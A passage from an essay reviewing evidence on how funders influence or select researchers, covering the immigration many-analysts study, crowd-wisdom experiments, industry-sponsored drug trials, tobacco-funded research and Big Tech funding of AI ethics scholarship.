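Borjas and Breznau classified 31 teams as pro-immigration and nine as anti-immigration. The groups' raw averages were close, but 11.9 per cent of the anti-immigration teams' estimates were negative and statistically significant, against 2.8 per cent of the pro-immigration teams' estimates. After adjusting for discipline, skill, experience and team size, Borjas and Breznau found a gap between the groups equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates.

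Five design choices in combination accounted for about two-thirds of this gap. They included how to measure immigration, which countries to include and whether to use the latest survey. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the lowest results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the highest. However, part of this pattern follows from how Borjas and Breznau rate each combination. They use the average result of the models that used it, so the rating of a combination that only one team tried depends entirely on that team's result.

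Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the finding's numbers but argued that they depended on a coding error. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that takes the critics' side, explains that Borjas and Breznau compared teams with the same disciplinary make-up, so any team alone in its category dropped out of the estimate. Four teams dropped out this way, and their 80 estimates contradicted the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl restored these teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They also tried 84 versions of the analysis, and 81 showed no detectable effect.

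Borjas and Breznau had run 883 versions of their own and found an effect in 88 per cent of them, using a looser threshold for significance. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny any coding error and stand by their conclusions. Two pairs of competent researchers have therefore reached different answers from the same data, on the question of whether competent researchers analysing the same data reach different answers.

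I don't put much weight on the link with ideology. It rests heavily on nine teams and appears clearly only after adjustment, and Borjas and Breznau themselves call their evidence exploratory. In City Journal, they describe the average impact as small. A reader commenting under the blog post raises a more basic doubt, that some libertarians favour immigration because it might reduce support for the welfare state, and so would welcome the "anti-immigration" result.

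### What a funder could do with the variation

The disagreement is about what explains the spread of results, but selection by funders depends mainly on the spread existing. Because the 71 honest teams' answers fell on both sides of zero, a company like the one in Holman and Bruner's simulation would have teams to choose from.

The differences between teams' results must also last from one study to the next. Suppose a funder backs the ten teams whose latest results it liked best. If those results were luck, the teams' next results will vary as widely as everyone else's, and the funder will have gained nothing. If they came from habits, such as always measuring immigration in the same way, the next results will lean the same way too. Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke's teams answered one question on one occasion, so their experiment does not show whether the differences came from habit or luck. There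 is some reason to expect habit, because researchers learn their methods in training and disciplines prefer different ones. But design choices in the immigration data mattered much only in combination, so a funder reading a grant proposal might struggle to predict the direction of the results.

Teams may also disagree less about methods than it seems. Auspurg and Bruderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, re-examined an experiment in which 29 teams used the same data to study whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. They argue that the results diverged mainly because the research question was unclear. If they are right, the teams' statistics are less of a concern, but a funder can still favour researchers who interpret an unclear question in a convenient way. In the heart-drug case, the convenient interpretation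 was that a drug worked if it made the heartbeat regular.

Honest researchers can also bias their results by looking harder for mistakes when a result surprises them. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here!*, tested this during recruitment for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. Applicants did a coding task in which it was easy to make a simple error. The error produced an expected result for some applicants, chosen at random, and a surprising one for the rest. Applicants were more likely to catch the error when the result surprised them. Checking a surprising result is good practice, but mistakes then survive more often when they agree with what people already think. In a field where most people share the funder's view, the surviving mistakes would tend to support it.

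### Seeing what others think

Expectations also come from other people. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss police had registered in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered each question five times, earning money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's answers on another two, and no information about the others' answers on the remaining two.

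The experiment concerns a simple piece of mathematics. If error means the squared distance from the truth, and diversity means the average squared distance from the group's mean, then

group's error = average individual error − diversity

Suppose four experts estimate how many plane trees a city will lose, and the true number is 100. They say 60, 90, 120 and 150. Their mean is 105, so the group's squared error is 25. This equals the average individual squared error (1,150) minus the diversity, which is the average squared distance of the estimates from their mean (1,125). The experts now see the mean, and each moves halfway towards it, to 82.5, 97.5, 112.5 and 127.5. The average individual squared error falls to about 306 and the diversity to about 281, but the group's squared error is still 25 because the mean hasn't changed.

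Lorenz and colleagues found much the same thing. When students could see others' answers, their estimates drew together without making the group significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of their range of estimates. In the tree example, a true number of 70 would have been inside the experts' original range but outside the new one, so a city that planned only for the new range would have been unprepared. Students who saw others' answers also became more confident than those who didn't.

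This happened under very mild influence, since nobody argued, led the group or had a reputation. The harm was smaller on easier questions and when people started out more confident in their answers.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, reached a more optimistic conclusion, but with a condition. They recruited people online to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. Participants answered each question three times, with one minute for each answer, and between rounds they saw the average answer of the people they were connected to. The study ran 13 trials with each of two kinds of 40-person network. In one kind, everyone had four neighbours. In the other, a star, one randomly chosen person was connected to all 39 others, who had no other connections.

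In the equal networks, the error of the group's mean answer fell from 0.70 to 0.62 standard deviations, and it fell in 12 of the 13 trials. It hardly changed in control groups whose members saw nobody else's answers. The mean improved because people who were further from the truth tended to change their answers more, even among people whose answers were equally far from their neighbours' answers. This moved the mean towards the answers of the more accurate people.

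In the star networks, whether the group became more accurate depended on the central person's first answer. When that answer was on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, the group's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32. When it was on the other side, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. The central person could help the group without being more accurate than its mean. If the truth is 100 and the group's mean is 90, a central person who says 130 still pulls the group in the right direction.

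Everyone in the Zurich groups had equal influence, so they belong with Becker's equal networks rather than with the stars, and the two sets of results are closer than they look. Estimates converged in both, and the group's error also fell slightly in Zurich, though not reliably. Lorenz and colleagues attributed that fall to a peculiarity of their questions. A few students guessed enormous numbers, so the ordinary average of first guesses about murders was 838 when the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which extreme guesses affect less and which was 174. But they had shown the students the ordinary average, which pulled low guesses up towards the truth.

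Lorenz and colleagues gave all participants equal influence and tested whether an outsider could still tell from the range of answers where the truth might lie, while Becker and colleagues varied who had influence and tested whether the mean became more accurate. Both findings can be right, because a group whose members have equal influence can end up with a slightly more accurate mean but much too narrow a range.

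Whether social influence helps a crowd depends on more than how centralised its network is. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key property of a network for the wisdom of crowds. But Almaatouq (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 participants and found that the network alone did not explain when influence helped. The later paper *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* also points to what people believed before they saw anyone else's answer.

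A research field with one main funder partly resembles the star, because everybody pays attention to the funder's view of what is promising and few researchers have an audience that large. The analogy fails where scientists read one another's work and look at the evidence themselves, which the 39 people at the edge of the star could not do. Becker and colleagues also chose the central person at random, and a person's accuracy on one question predicted almost nothing about their accuracy on the next. A foundation may well know more than a random person, but it can also hold the same mistaken view for twenty years. In the experiment, the question changed every few minutes, so a central person's mistakes would not all point the same way for long.

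### From an hour to a career

Most of these tasks took minutes or hours, and the participants had little at stake, apart from Ferman and Finamor's job applicants. The effects could grow over a career. Murrie's experts worked for one side once, but outside an experiment an expert may work for the same side for years, and the lawyers choose her partly because she already leans their way. A researcher who depends on one funder is in a similar position, and she will also train students.

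A research career also leaves time for errors to be corrected, which none of the laboratory tasks allowed. In the dispute over the immigration study, for example, critics responded in the same year that the paper appeared, using public data and without needing its authors' permission. But not all checking would reveal a tilted field. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* covers 110 articles from leading journals and reports that its authors reproduced more than 85 per cent of the published claims. Running the same code on the same data can expose mistakes, but if a funder has favoured people who make one set of reasonable choices, the rerun will repeat those choices. Detecting the tilt requires a researcher who makes different choices and has the funding to do the work.

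Peer review can reduce a field's tilt or deepen it. Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments in which reviewers judged studies identical except for their conclusions. In one, left-leaning psychologists ranked a manuscript higher when it found that student activists had greater well-being. In the other, Norwegian researchers judged a study's design to be better when its conclusion suited left-liberal views. Referees who judge studies this way would deepen any tilt that a field already had.

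The immigration experiment used a stricter kind of review, in which four or five researchers from other teams scored each design anonymously, without seeing its results. Moderate teams received higher marks on average than either pro-immigration or anti-immigration teams. Hiding the results seems to have restrained both sides. But Borjas and Breznau point out that the referees may have preferred conventional designs, and that an unconventional one may be nearer the truth. Where a funder's favourite method has become the convention, hiding the results would not remove the referees' preference for it.

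## Statistical studies of sponsors' results and researchers' choice of topic

Unlike experts in an experiment, who can be assigned to sides at random, scientists are not randomly assigned to sponsors. When company-funded studies favour the company's product, the cause may be influence, selection, or a product that really is better. Statisticians have found ways to rule out some of these explanations, mostly in medicine, where many trials address nearly the same question and most trial reports name the funder.

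### Sponsored drug trials

The standard work on result bias is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, published by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Andreas Lundh and four colleagues updated it in 2017, pooling 75 papers that each compared trials of drugs or medical devices by sponsor. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials in those papers at more than 8,000.

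Manufacturer-sponsored trials reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other trials, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 50 of 100 independent trials had favourable efficacy results, about 64 of 100 sponsored trials would. Only four papers compared findings on harms, and their combined estimate was too imprecise to show a difference in either direction. The conclusions of sponsored trials also agreed with their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias arises when people write up their findings.

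Lundh and his colleagues checked the trials for the usual signs of a badly run study, such as staff being able to foresee which treatment the next patient would get or too many patients dropping out, and found no difference by sponsor. The sponsored trials did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment.

This can happen because such checks cover how a trial was run, not whether the comparison was fair. A company can randomise and blind a trial properly while testing its drug against a weak rival, or against too small a dose of a strong one. A 2006 overview described in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* found that most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. The pattern persists in more recent trials. *The Impact of Industry Funding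 on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* covers 157 trials published in three leading medical journals between 2018 and 2020. The industry-funded trials more often had positive results, and more often used a placebo or no comparison treatment.

Cochrane concludes that sponsorship by the manufacturer "leads to" more favourable results, which is a stronger claim than a comparison of this kind can support. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* lists four explanations that Joel Lexchin, one of Lundh's co-authors, suggested in a 2003 review. Three of them are faults, namely poor-quality research, unequal doses and unpublished trials, but the fourth is that companies may choose to fund trials of drugs they consider better than the competition.

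### Sponsors who pick winners

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites an average cost of 35 million dollars for a late-stage trial, so a company has good reason not to test a drug it expects to fail. If companies are good at spotting promising drugs, their trials will succeed more often without anyone doing anything wrong. Similarly, a philanthropist whose grantees keep confirming the ideas she funds could reply that she may have good judgement.

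Oostrom tested whether sponsorship affects results by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor and paid for fourteen trials against its rival Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in twelve of them. Three other trials compared the two drugs without Wyeth as the sole funder, and Effexor came out ahead in one. The difference can't be explained by Wyeth having chosen a better drug to sell, because all the trials compared the same two drugs.

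Her method is called difference-in-differences, and her data on paroxetine, another antidepressant, show how it works. In trials sponsored by the drug's maker, 47 per cent of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, compared with 31 per cent on a placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25 and 23 per cent, a gap of 2 points. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves a sponsorship effect of 14 points. The method compares gaps because patients in some trials improve more than in others whatever they take, as the placebo figures show.

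Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective, relative to the other treatments in its trial, when its own maker was involved. This result comes mainly from the antidepressant trials, as there were too few antipsychotic trials to show an effect on their own. When Oostrom kept only trials that took place after a drug's approval, the effect shrank by just 15 per cent, so any innocent differences between trials at different stages of a drug's life probably don't explain most of it.

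She also found that industry's defenders were partly right. Companies did test more effective drugs than governments and universities did, but they also tested them against weaker competing drugs. Both practices widen the gap between the results of sponsored and unsponsored trials. Attributing the whole gap to bias therefore gives companies too little credit for the drugs they chose and blames researchers for a choice of competing drug that the sponsor may have made.

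Most of the remaining effect came from which trials were published. Trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published, and when Oostrom added unpublished trials to her data, the effect shrank. She found no sign that sponsors had chosen trial lengths, doses or patients that favoured their drugs, though they may have chosen other favourable features that she couldn't observe. The effect was also smaller after leading medical journals required researchers to register trials in advance, which makes a missing result easier to notice.

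In psychiatric drug research, then, money mostly affected which findings were published, rather than changing the findings or selecting researchers who already agreed. Suppose two equally good drugs, A and B, are compared in twenty trials, ten paid for by each maker, and each drug wins half of each set by chance. Each company publishes its drug's five wins and only one of its five losses. A then wins five of the six published trials from its own maker and one of the six from B's maker. Every published trial is honest, and the twelve together still correctly show the drugs to be equal, with six wins each. If A's maker were the only one with money, the whole literature would consist of its six trials.

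This fits another of Oostrom's results. The sponsorship effect was 39 per cent when she compared company trials with unsponsored ones, but 83 per cent when she compared only industry-funded trials. A second company often has a rival drug to promote, besides having no stake in the first company's drug. Competition between sponsors therefore increases their disagreement, but it also improves the overall record as long as someone reads both sides.

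### When the sponsor has a say

Another way to compare similar trials is to compare them within a meta-analysis, which pools trials of the same treatment for the same outcome. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies that did this, covering 2,725 trials. It used a ratio of odds ratios. If a treatment multiplies the odds of dying by 0.80 in independent trials and by 0.72 in commercial trials, the ratio is 0.72 divided by 0.80, or 0.90. A ratio below 1 means that the commercial trials show a larger benefit.

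The overall ratio was 0.95, too close to 1 to rule out chance. Some of the eight studies recorded only who paid for each trial, while others assessed the risk that the funder had influenced it. In the first group, funding made no detectable difference (the ratio was 1.06, if anything in the other direction). In the second, trials with a high risk of influence exaggerated benefits by 12 per cent on average. Nejstgaard and her colleagues had planned this split in advance, which makes it more credible than one found by searching the data, but they still asked for confirmation.

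Control plausibly matters because a sponsor that controls a study has much more opportunity to affect its results than a foundation that only provides the money. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, explains that companies control most of the trials they initiate, often by contract, and that some sponsors restrict what investigators may publish.

That is reassuring for hands-off donors, but the method compares only trials that measured the same outcome, since only those enter the same meta-analysis. In the heart-drug disaster, company-backed cardiologists measured heart rhythm while others counted deaths. Their studies would have gone into separate meta-analyses, and comparisons within either one would not have revealed the problem. This kind of test can therefore miss the harm caused by selecting researchers for their methods.

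The finding about funding as such may not hold either. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe a larger database of 4,936 trials in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. Their preliminary ratio for commercial funding is 0.90, with a margin of error that excludes 1. This ratio is not from their main analysis, and it comes from the largest of their 17 source studies, which supplied only about a fifth of the trials.

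### Fields without a tilt, or with the opposite one

In some fields, studies have found little or no link between funders' interests and trial results. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials* covers 178 trials in hand surgery and reports no relationship between conflicts of interest and results that suited the funder. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a study of heart and circulation trials, gives a ratio of 1.01, which is almost no difference. However, this is weak evidence that funding had no effect, because industry had paid for 88 per cent of the trials and there were few independent ones for comparison. When one kind of funder pays for nearly all the trials in a field, such comparisons can miss its influence.

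Animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, showed the opposite pattern. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that studies without industry money gave higher estimates of how well the drugs worked. The difference remained among studies that blinded their investigators and among those that accounted for all their animals.

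A plausible explanation is that companies and university scientists wanted different things at that stage. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses a fortune if an animal study overstates the drug's benefits, while a university scientist needs a result that a journal will publish. If so, the company's interest made it more careful, though the same interest might have the opposite effect a few years later, when the drug was on sale. Independent funding is not a neutral baseline, because government and charity grants also create incentives, and the researchers who do well under them may have their own reasons to find an effect.

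### Drinks, central banks and gas

Outside drug research, analysts seldom have dozens of trials of the same thing, so they find it harder to separate influence from selection. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's maker had funded the study than when industry had not. If half the independent studies were favourable, 80 to 89 per cent of the funded ones would be.

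The results are more striking for the interventional studies, which gave people or animals something and observed the effects. None of the 16 funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the other 19. But the 206 publications covered different drinks and different aspects of health. A juice company that studies vitamins is more likely to get a favourable result than a dentist who studies teeth, so the gap may partly reflect the choice of topic.

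Some sponsors, such as central banks, employ the researchers who study their policies. In *Fifty Shades of QE* (2021), Brian Fabo and colleagues compared estimates of the effects of quantitative easing, the policy of buying bonds with newly created money to support the economy. Papers by central bankers reported larger effects on output and inflation than papers by academics, and their abstracts used more positive language. Central bankers who found larger effects on output later had better careers.

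The banks' economists may have bent their estimates to please their employers, and Fabo and colleagues' survey found that bank management was substantially involved in research. But people who believe that monetary policy is powerful also have more reason to join a central bank than people who doubt it. The career finding is consistent with both explanations, since the prospect of promotion could tempt economists to report big effects, or banks could promote economists who had sincerely found them. Central bankers may also simply know more about how their own policy worked. The comparison still shows that a reader who wants an average of expert opinion needs to know how many of the experts work for central banks.

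For *Favourability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centres* (2022), Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp used software to score the tone of the centres' reports. Centres with fossil-fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy, while centres that depended less on such funding were more neutral about gas and more favourable towards solar and hydroelectric power.

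A gas company would naturally fund a centre whose director already held the respectable opinion that gas is a useful step away from coal. A study could better separate influence from selection by following the same centre, and ideally the same authors, before and after a large gift. A change of tone among people who stayed would point to influence. If the tone changed only because new people had arrived, the gift would have had its effect through hiring. Tone is also a rough measure, because a report can be both favourable to gas and accurate, so tone scores do not show which centres were right.

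### Which questions get asked

Alice Fabbri and colleagues, in *The influence of industry sponsorship on the research agenda* (2018), reviewed studies of how industry steers research agendas, mostly in health. Studies that compared topics by sponsor found that industry favoured questions about products and activities it could sell. Studies of internal documents found that companies, including those in the tobacco industry, deliberately promoted whole lines of research that supported their legal and political positions. The documents are valuable because they record intent, which counts of topics cannot show, since a company that studies its own products may only be trying to improve them.

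The food industry looks more strategic. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a separate study in which Fabbri and colleagues sorted research projects sponsored by food companies by topic. Forty per cent were about lack of physical activity, and 10 per cent were about eating highly processed food. Food companies know far more about food than about exercise, so expertise is a poor explanation for the difference.

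*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, which Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues posted in January 2026, applies the same idea to social media. They collected 295 papers by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some of their sister journals. A paper counted as tied to industry if any author had worked for, taken money from or collaborated with staff of Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the three to five years for which the journals require disclosure. Forty-nine per cent of the papers had such a tie, but readers could see one in only 20 per cent.

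This definition is broad enough to include a paper if one of its ten authors wrote something with a Microsoft employee three years earlier, and collaboration was the most common kind of tie. But public records miss many ties. Where editors' CVs were available, public sources had recorded only 14 per cent of the years in which the editors received company funding.

Half the papers had an author with a tie to industry, but only 21 per cent of the authors had one. The top tenth of authors accounted for 79 per cent of the support, counted in years of funding or collaboration with each company. Authors with three or more papers in the set were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Editors were more likely to have a tie than authors in general, with 34 per cent having one.

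Selection by funders would produce this pattern, but so would companies pursuing famous scientists, or productive people having so many collaborators that some were bound to work at Google. The researchers say they can't tell whether prominence brings ties or the reverse. They did find that editors with industry ties handled papers by their own current or recent co-authors in 11 per cent of cases, and they found no such cases among editors without ties.

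To look for agenda steering, the researchers grouped papers that cited the same earlier work, which produced five topics. The share of papers with industry ties was close to the overall figure in mental health, political behaviour and the analysis of social networks. It was higher in research on why people share misinformation, and lower in research on platform dynamics, or how content and influence move through the networks. There were nearly twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on platform dynamics, although each received about half as many academic citations.

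The worry is that research on the popular topic attributes the problem to users, when research on the neglected one might show that the product is at fault. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argued in 2025 that technology companies favour shifting blame from their products to users, as fossil-fuel companies did when they sponsored work on personal carbon footprints. Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on "nudges", such as labels that discourage people from sharing a false story. Effective nudges benefit everyone, including companies that don't want to redesign their feeds.

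Differences in research costs may explain some of the pattern. Experiments on false headlines need paid participants, whereas in the mid-2010s most platforms let researchers download large amounts of data, so a scientist could study how posts spread without a grant. Ties to companies would then be rare in that topic because the research was cheap. The steering can still do harm, since a topic that companies sponsor will grow whatever their reasons.

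Companies can also steer a field by supplying its tools. In *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?*, Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) surveyed 100 papers from a leading 2022 conference on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Eighty-seven of them used at least one pre-trained model, a language model that somebody else had already trained at great expense, and nearly all such models came from industry. Only 13.3 per cent of the papers in the field's main archive that year had industry authors, but industry's share of the datasets, models and earlier results that the surveyed papers relied on was more than three times as high. A student who uses a free model can only study questions that the available models can answer, even though she owes its maker nothing.

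Aitken and colleagues say this isn't proof of capture. They think it is extremely difficult to tell capture from useful collaboration without evidence of intent or some way of knowing what the field would have done otherwise. Comparisons of corporate and academic papers on AI safety have the same problem. They also cite a 2005 study by Gulbrandsen and Smeby, which found that academics with industry funding published more and could examine more novel and interesting topics. Sponsors may sometimes improve an agenda, or they may recruit academics who were already productive and full of ideas, so it is hard to separate influence from selection even when the outcome is good.

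### The price of changing a scientist's topic

If funders steer research agendas by changing what individual scientists work on, it should be possible to measure how much money that takes. The economist Kyle Myers tried to do this in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) by studying the US National Institutes of Health, which funds most of its research through open competition but sometimes sets money aside for a topic it chooses. Each of these special calls for proposals is close to some scientists' existing work and far from others'.

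Myers measured how far a funding call was from each scientist's usual work by comparing the text of the call with what the scientist had already written. He then looked at who applied. Scientists are more likely to apply when a call offers more money and less likely when it is further from their usual work. If an extra million dollars attracts as many applicants as moving the call a certain distance closer to their work, then it costs roughly a million dollars to move scientists that far.

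Myers found that it took a substantial amount of money to get scientists to work on something only slightly different. His method is a better guide to cause than a count of topics, because he could see how the same kind of scientist responded to different offers. His conclusion still depends on the richer calls not being more attractive for other reasons he couldn't measure, such as a sudden breakthrough that interested both the agency and the scientists.

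The result suggests that influencing a field's established researchers is expensive. The founder of the plane-tree foundation would have to pay a soil scientist a lot to take up fungi, but she could fund a fungus laboratory at the ordinary rate and let it train students who had no topic yet. A funder who pays attention to costs will therefore tend to select researchers rather than influence them, even if she never thinks of it in those terms.

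A field's only funder could probably get scientists to change topic for less money. The scientists Myers studied could ignore a special call and apply for an ordinary grant, often from the same agency. A scientist with no other source of money must choose between the new topic and leaving research, and may therefore switch quite quickly.

Myers also estimated how productive the grants were. More productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may have more than offset the extra cost of directing the research. An agency that directs research may therefore get better work for its money. Whether the field also ends up with better questions depends on what those scientists would have studied without that direction.

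### After a star dies

A field can lean towards one person's ideas even if that person controls no funding. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). The title comes from a remark attributed to the physicist Max Planck that new ideas win because their opponents eventually die.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" tracks the number of papers in the specialties of eminent life scientists who died while still active, before and after each death. It compares these specialties with similar ones whose stars had lived. Deaths make a better test than retirements because an early death usually has nothing to do with the state of the subject, whereas a scientist may retire when her subject is running out of ideas. If a specialty changes after a death in a way that the comparison specialties don't, the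 star's absence is the likely reason.

After a star scientist died, their collaborators published less in the specialty, and people who had never worked with the star published more. Many of these people came from outside the specialty. They drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Apparently, the specialty had contained good questions that outsiders could have answered earlier but had not tried to answer.

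Few of the star scientists had been in a position to block grants or papers when they died, which suggests that outsiders had mostly stayed away by choice, out of deference or because they expected a poor reception. Outsiders also entered a field less readily after the star's death if the star's former collaborators were close-knit or had influence over money and journals.

No funder appears in this study. The specialty changed because different people were working in it, and nobody needs to have changed their mind. This is selection again, though here the scientists selected themselves. A dominant foundation could discourage outsiders in the same way without rejecting a single application. Unlike a scientist who dies at sixty-one, the foundation may stay dominant indefinitely, and a newcomer who waited for it to go would need a grant from somewhere else in the meantime.

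## Archival histories: tobacco, molecular biology and oceanography

Statistics rarely show what a funder wanted, but historians can sometimes find out from letters, memos and minutes. Tobacco companies paid for research but hid what they wanted from it. The Rockefeller Foundation, which supported much of the early work in molecular biology, was open about its aims. The US Navy needed its oceanographers to be right because its submarines depended on their work.

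### Tobacco

In December 1952, *Reader's Digest* ran an article linking cigarettes to lung cancer, and within a year researchers had shown that cigarette tar painted on mice caused tumours. Weatherall and colleagues recount how the heads of six American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, and agreed to respond with research of their own. In 1954 they set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research, and hired a prominent geneticist, C. C. Little, to run it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes the accompanying full-page advertisement, which ran in more than 400 newspapers and promised that the companies would cooperate with those protecting the public's health.

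The tobacco companies wanted to create doubt about whether smoking was dangerous. They didn't need the committee to find out, because their own research had already linked smoking to disease.

By 1986, the Council said, it had spent over 130 million dollars on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Abdalla and Abdalla accept these figures and say a considerable amount of the work was good. But most of the money went to research that had nothing to do with the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually made the funding decisions, and they turned down any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They looked for projects that might trace lung cancer to something else, such as keeping birds as pets. When they couldn't find any, they paid for basic research on cancer, which seemed less threatening.

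Individual companies did the same. According to History News Network's *Have Corporations Captured Social Science Research through Donations?*, R.J. Reynolds spent more than 45 million dollars in the 1970s and 1980s on research into the causes of cancer and other degenerative diseases, at universities including Harvard and Yale. The researchers studied genetics, stress, personality and environmental toxins. A geneticist with one of these grants could have done excellent work, believed what she published and helped patients. The company still gained, because each paper on genes made cancer look like a disease with many causes, of which smoking might be one.

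The companies could also benefit from a grant before the research produced any results. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors received a list of all the universities and medical schools the Council had supported, as evidence that the industry had acted responsibly.

The tobacco industry was glad to publicise the pathologist Wilhelm Hueper's doubts about how much lung cancer cigarettes caused, although he was no ally of business. In the 1930s he worked for the chemical company DuPont, which dismissed him after he linked bladder cancer among dye workers to the chemicals they handled. He later ran the environmental cancer section of the US National Cancer Institute, where he argued that asbestos and other industrial materials caused lung cancer. He thought his colleagues were exaggerating the role of cigarettes, and he feared that blaming smokers would let industrial manufacturers escape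 responsibility.

Hueper was right about asbestos but wrong about cigarettes, and he had reached both opinions through a career of studying factory workers. His mistake was understandable, because someone who has seen one industry after another deny harming its workers will naturally suspect that a new explanation serves those industries' interests. His asbestos research seemed to compete with the research on smoking only because the tobacco industry presented it that way. It later turned out that asbestos and smoking together are much more dangerous than either alone.

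The documents that came out of lawsuits, mostly in the 1990s, show beyond doubt what the companies intended, but they are much weaker evidence of what the companies achieved. Weatherall and colleagues concede that history alone can't easily isolate the effect of the research programme. Doctors and legislators smoked too, and the companies gave a lot of money to politicians, so governments might have acted slowly even if the industry had funded no research.

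### Why donors are not tobacco companies

The first difference between a tobacco company and a benevolent donor is that the company knew the answer to the research question and wanted to hide it, while a donor usually doesn't know the answer and wants to find out. If her grantees discover that her favourite theory is false, she only has to change her mind, whereas the tobacco companies stood to lose their customers.

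The companies also used methods unrelated to structural capture. Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds worked with politicians to cut off federal money to Stanton Glantz, a scientist who opposed them. Philip Morris secretly looked for European scientists with no previous ties to tobacco who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke. In Canada, Imperial Tobacco stopped paying for an annual law conference at the University of Toronto after law students there helped bring charges against a shop chain for selling tobacco to a minor. An honest donor does none of this, so any harm these methods did is not evidence about honest donors.

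The lessons about grantees apply better to fields with sincere funders. A geneticist funded by a cigarette company and one funded by a well-meaning foundation that suspects genes matter may run the same experiments, train the same students and neglect the same questions. The tobacco case shows that sincere researchers are not enough to protect a field, but it can't show what happens when the funder is sincere too.

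Historians also know more about what the tobacco companies were thinking, because lawsuits made the companies' internal documents public. Few people sue foundations, so the absence of embarrassing memos from a foundation's files proves little, although a foundation that opens its archive deserves some credit.

### Tobacco and Big Tech

Abdalla and Abdalla use the tobacco history to examine fourteen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. They argue that these companies' money can help them in the same ways that research grants helped the tobacco industry, by improving their image, influencing universities, influencing which questions scientists choose, and finding sympathetic academics.

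Their main evidence comes from the published records of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the professors whose funding they could establish, 52 per cent had received a grant or award from one of the companies at some point. Of the 33 in this group who had written at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI, 19 (58 per cent) had received such money. The figure rises to 32 of the 33 if doctoral fellowships and any past employment, including internships, are also counted.

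These numbers are weak evidence that the companies were trying to influence work on ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla also counted professors who work on AI in general, and 48 of the 83 with known funding had received company money, which is again 58 per cent. Technology companies apparently supported people who write about ethics roughly as often as they supported other AI researchers, as one would expect if they simply wanted AI research. The funding could still affect what the field says about ethics, but only as a by-product of who works on AI.

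The broadest measure also counts almost everyone as tied to industry. It would include Mohamed Abdalla, who discloses that he was once an intern at Google but still compared Google to a cigarette company. The measure puts him in the same group as a professor whose laboratory depends on Google's money, so we can't learn much about either from it.

Their evidence on conferences is closer to agenda steering. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops between 2015 and 2019 had at least one organiser with a current or recent tie to the companies. The exception was about financial services and featured the heads of AI at four big banks. Organisers choose the speakers and the questions, but we can't tell whether these organisers chose differently without comparing their programmes with those of workshops run by outsiders.

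A few cases resemble tobacco more directly. Leaked documents show Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in research on certain subjects, after consulting the policy and public relations teams. A former employee of Google's policy department described deliberately using a professor to influence policy.

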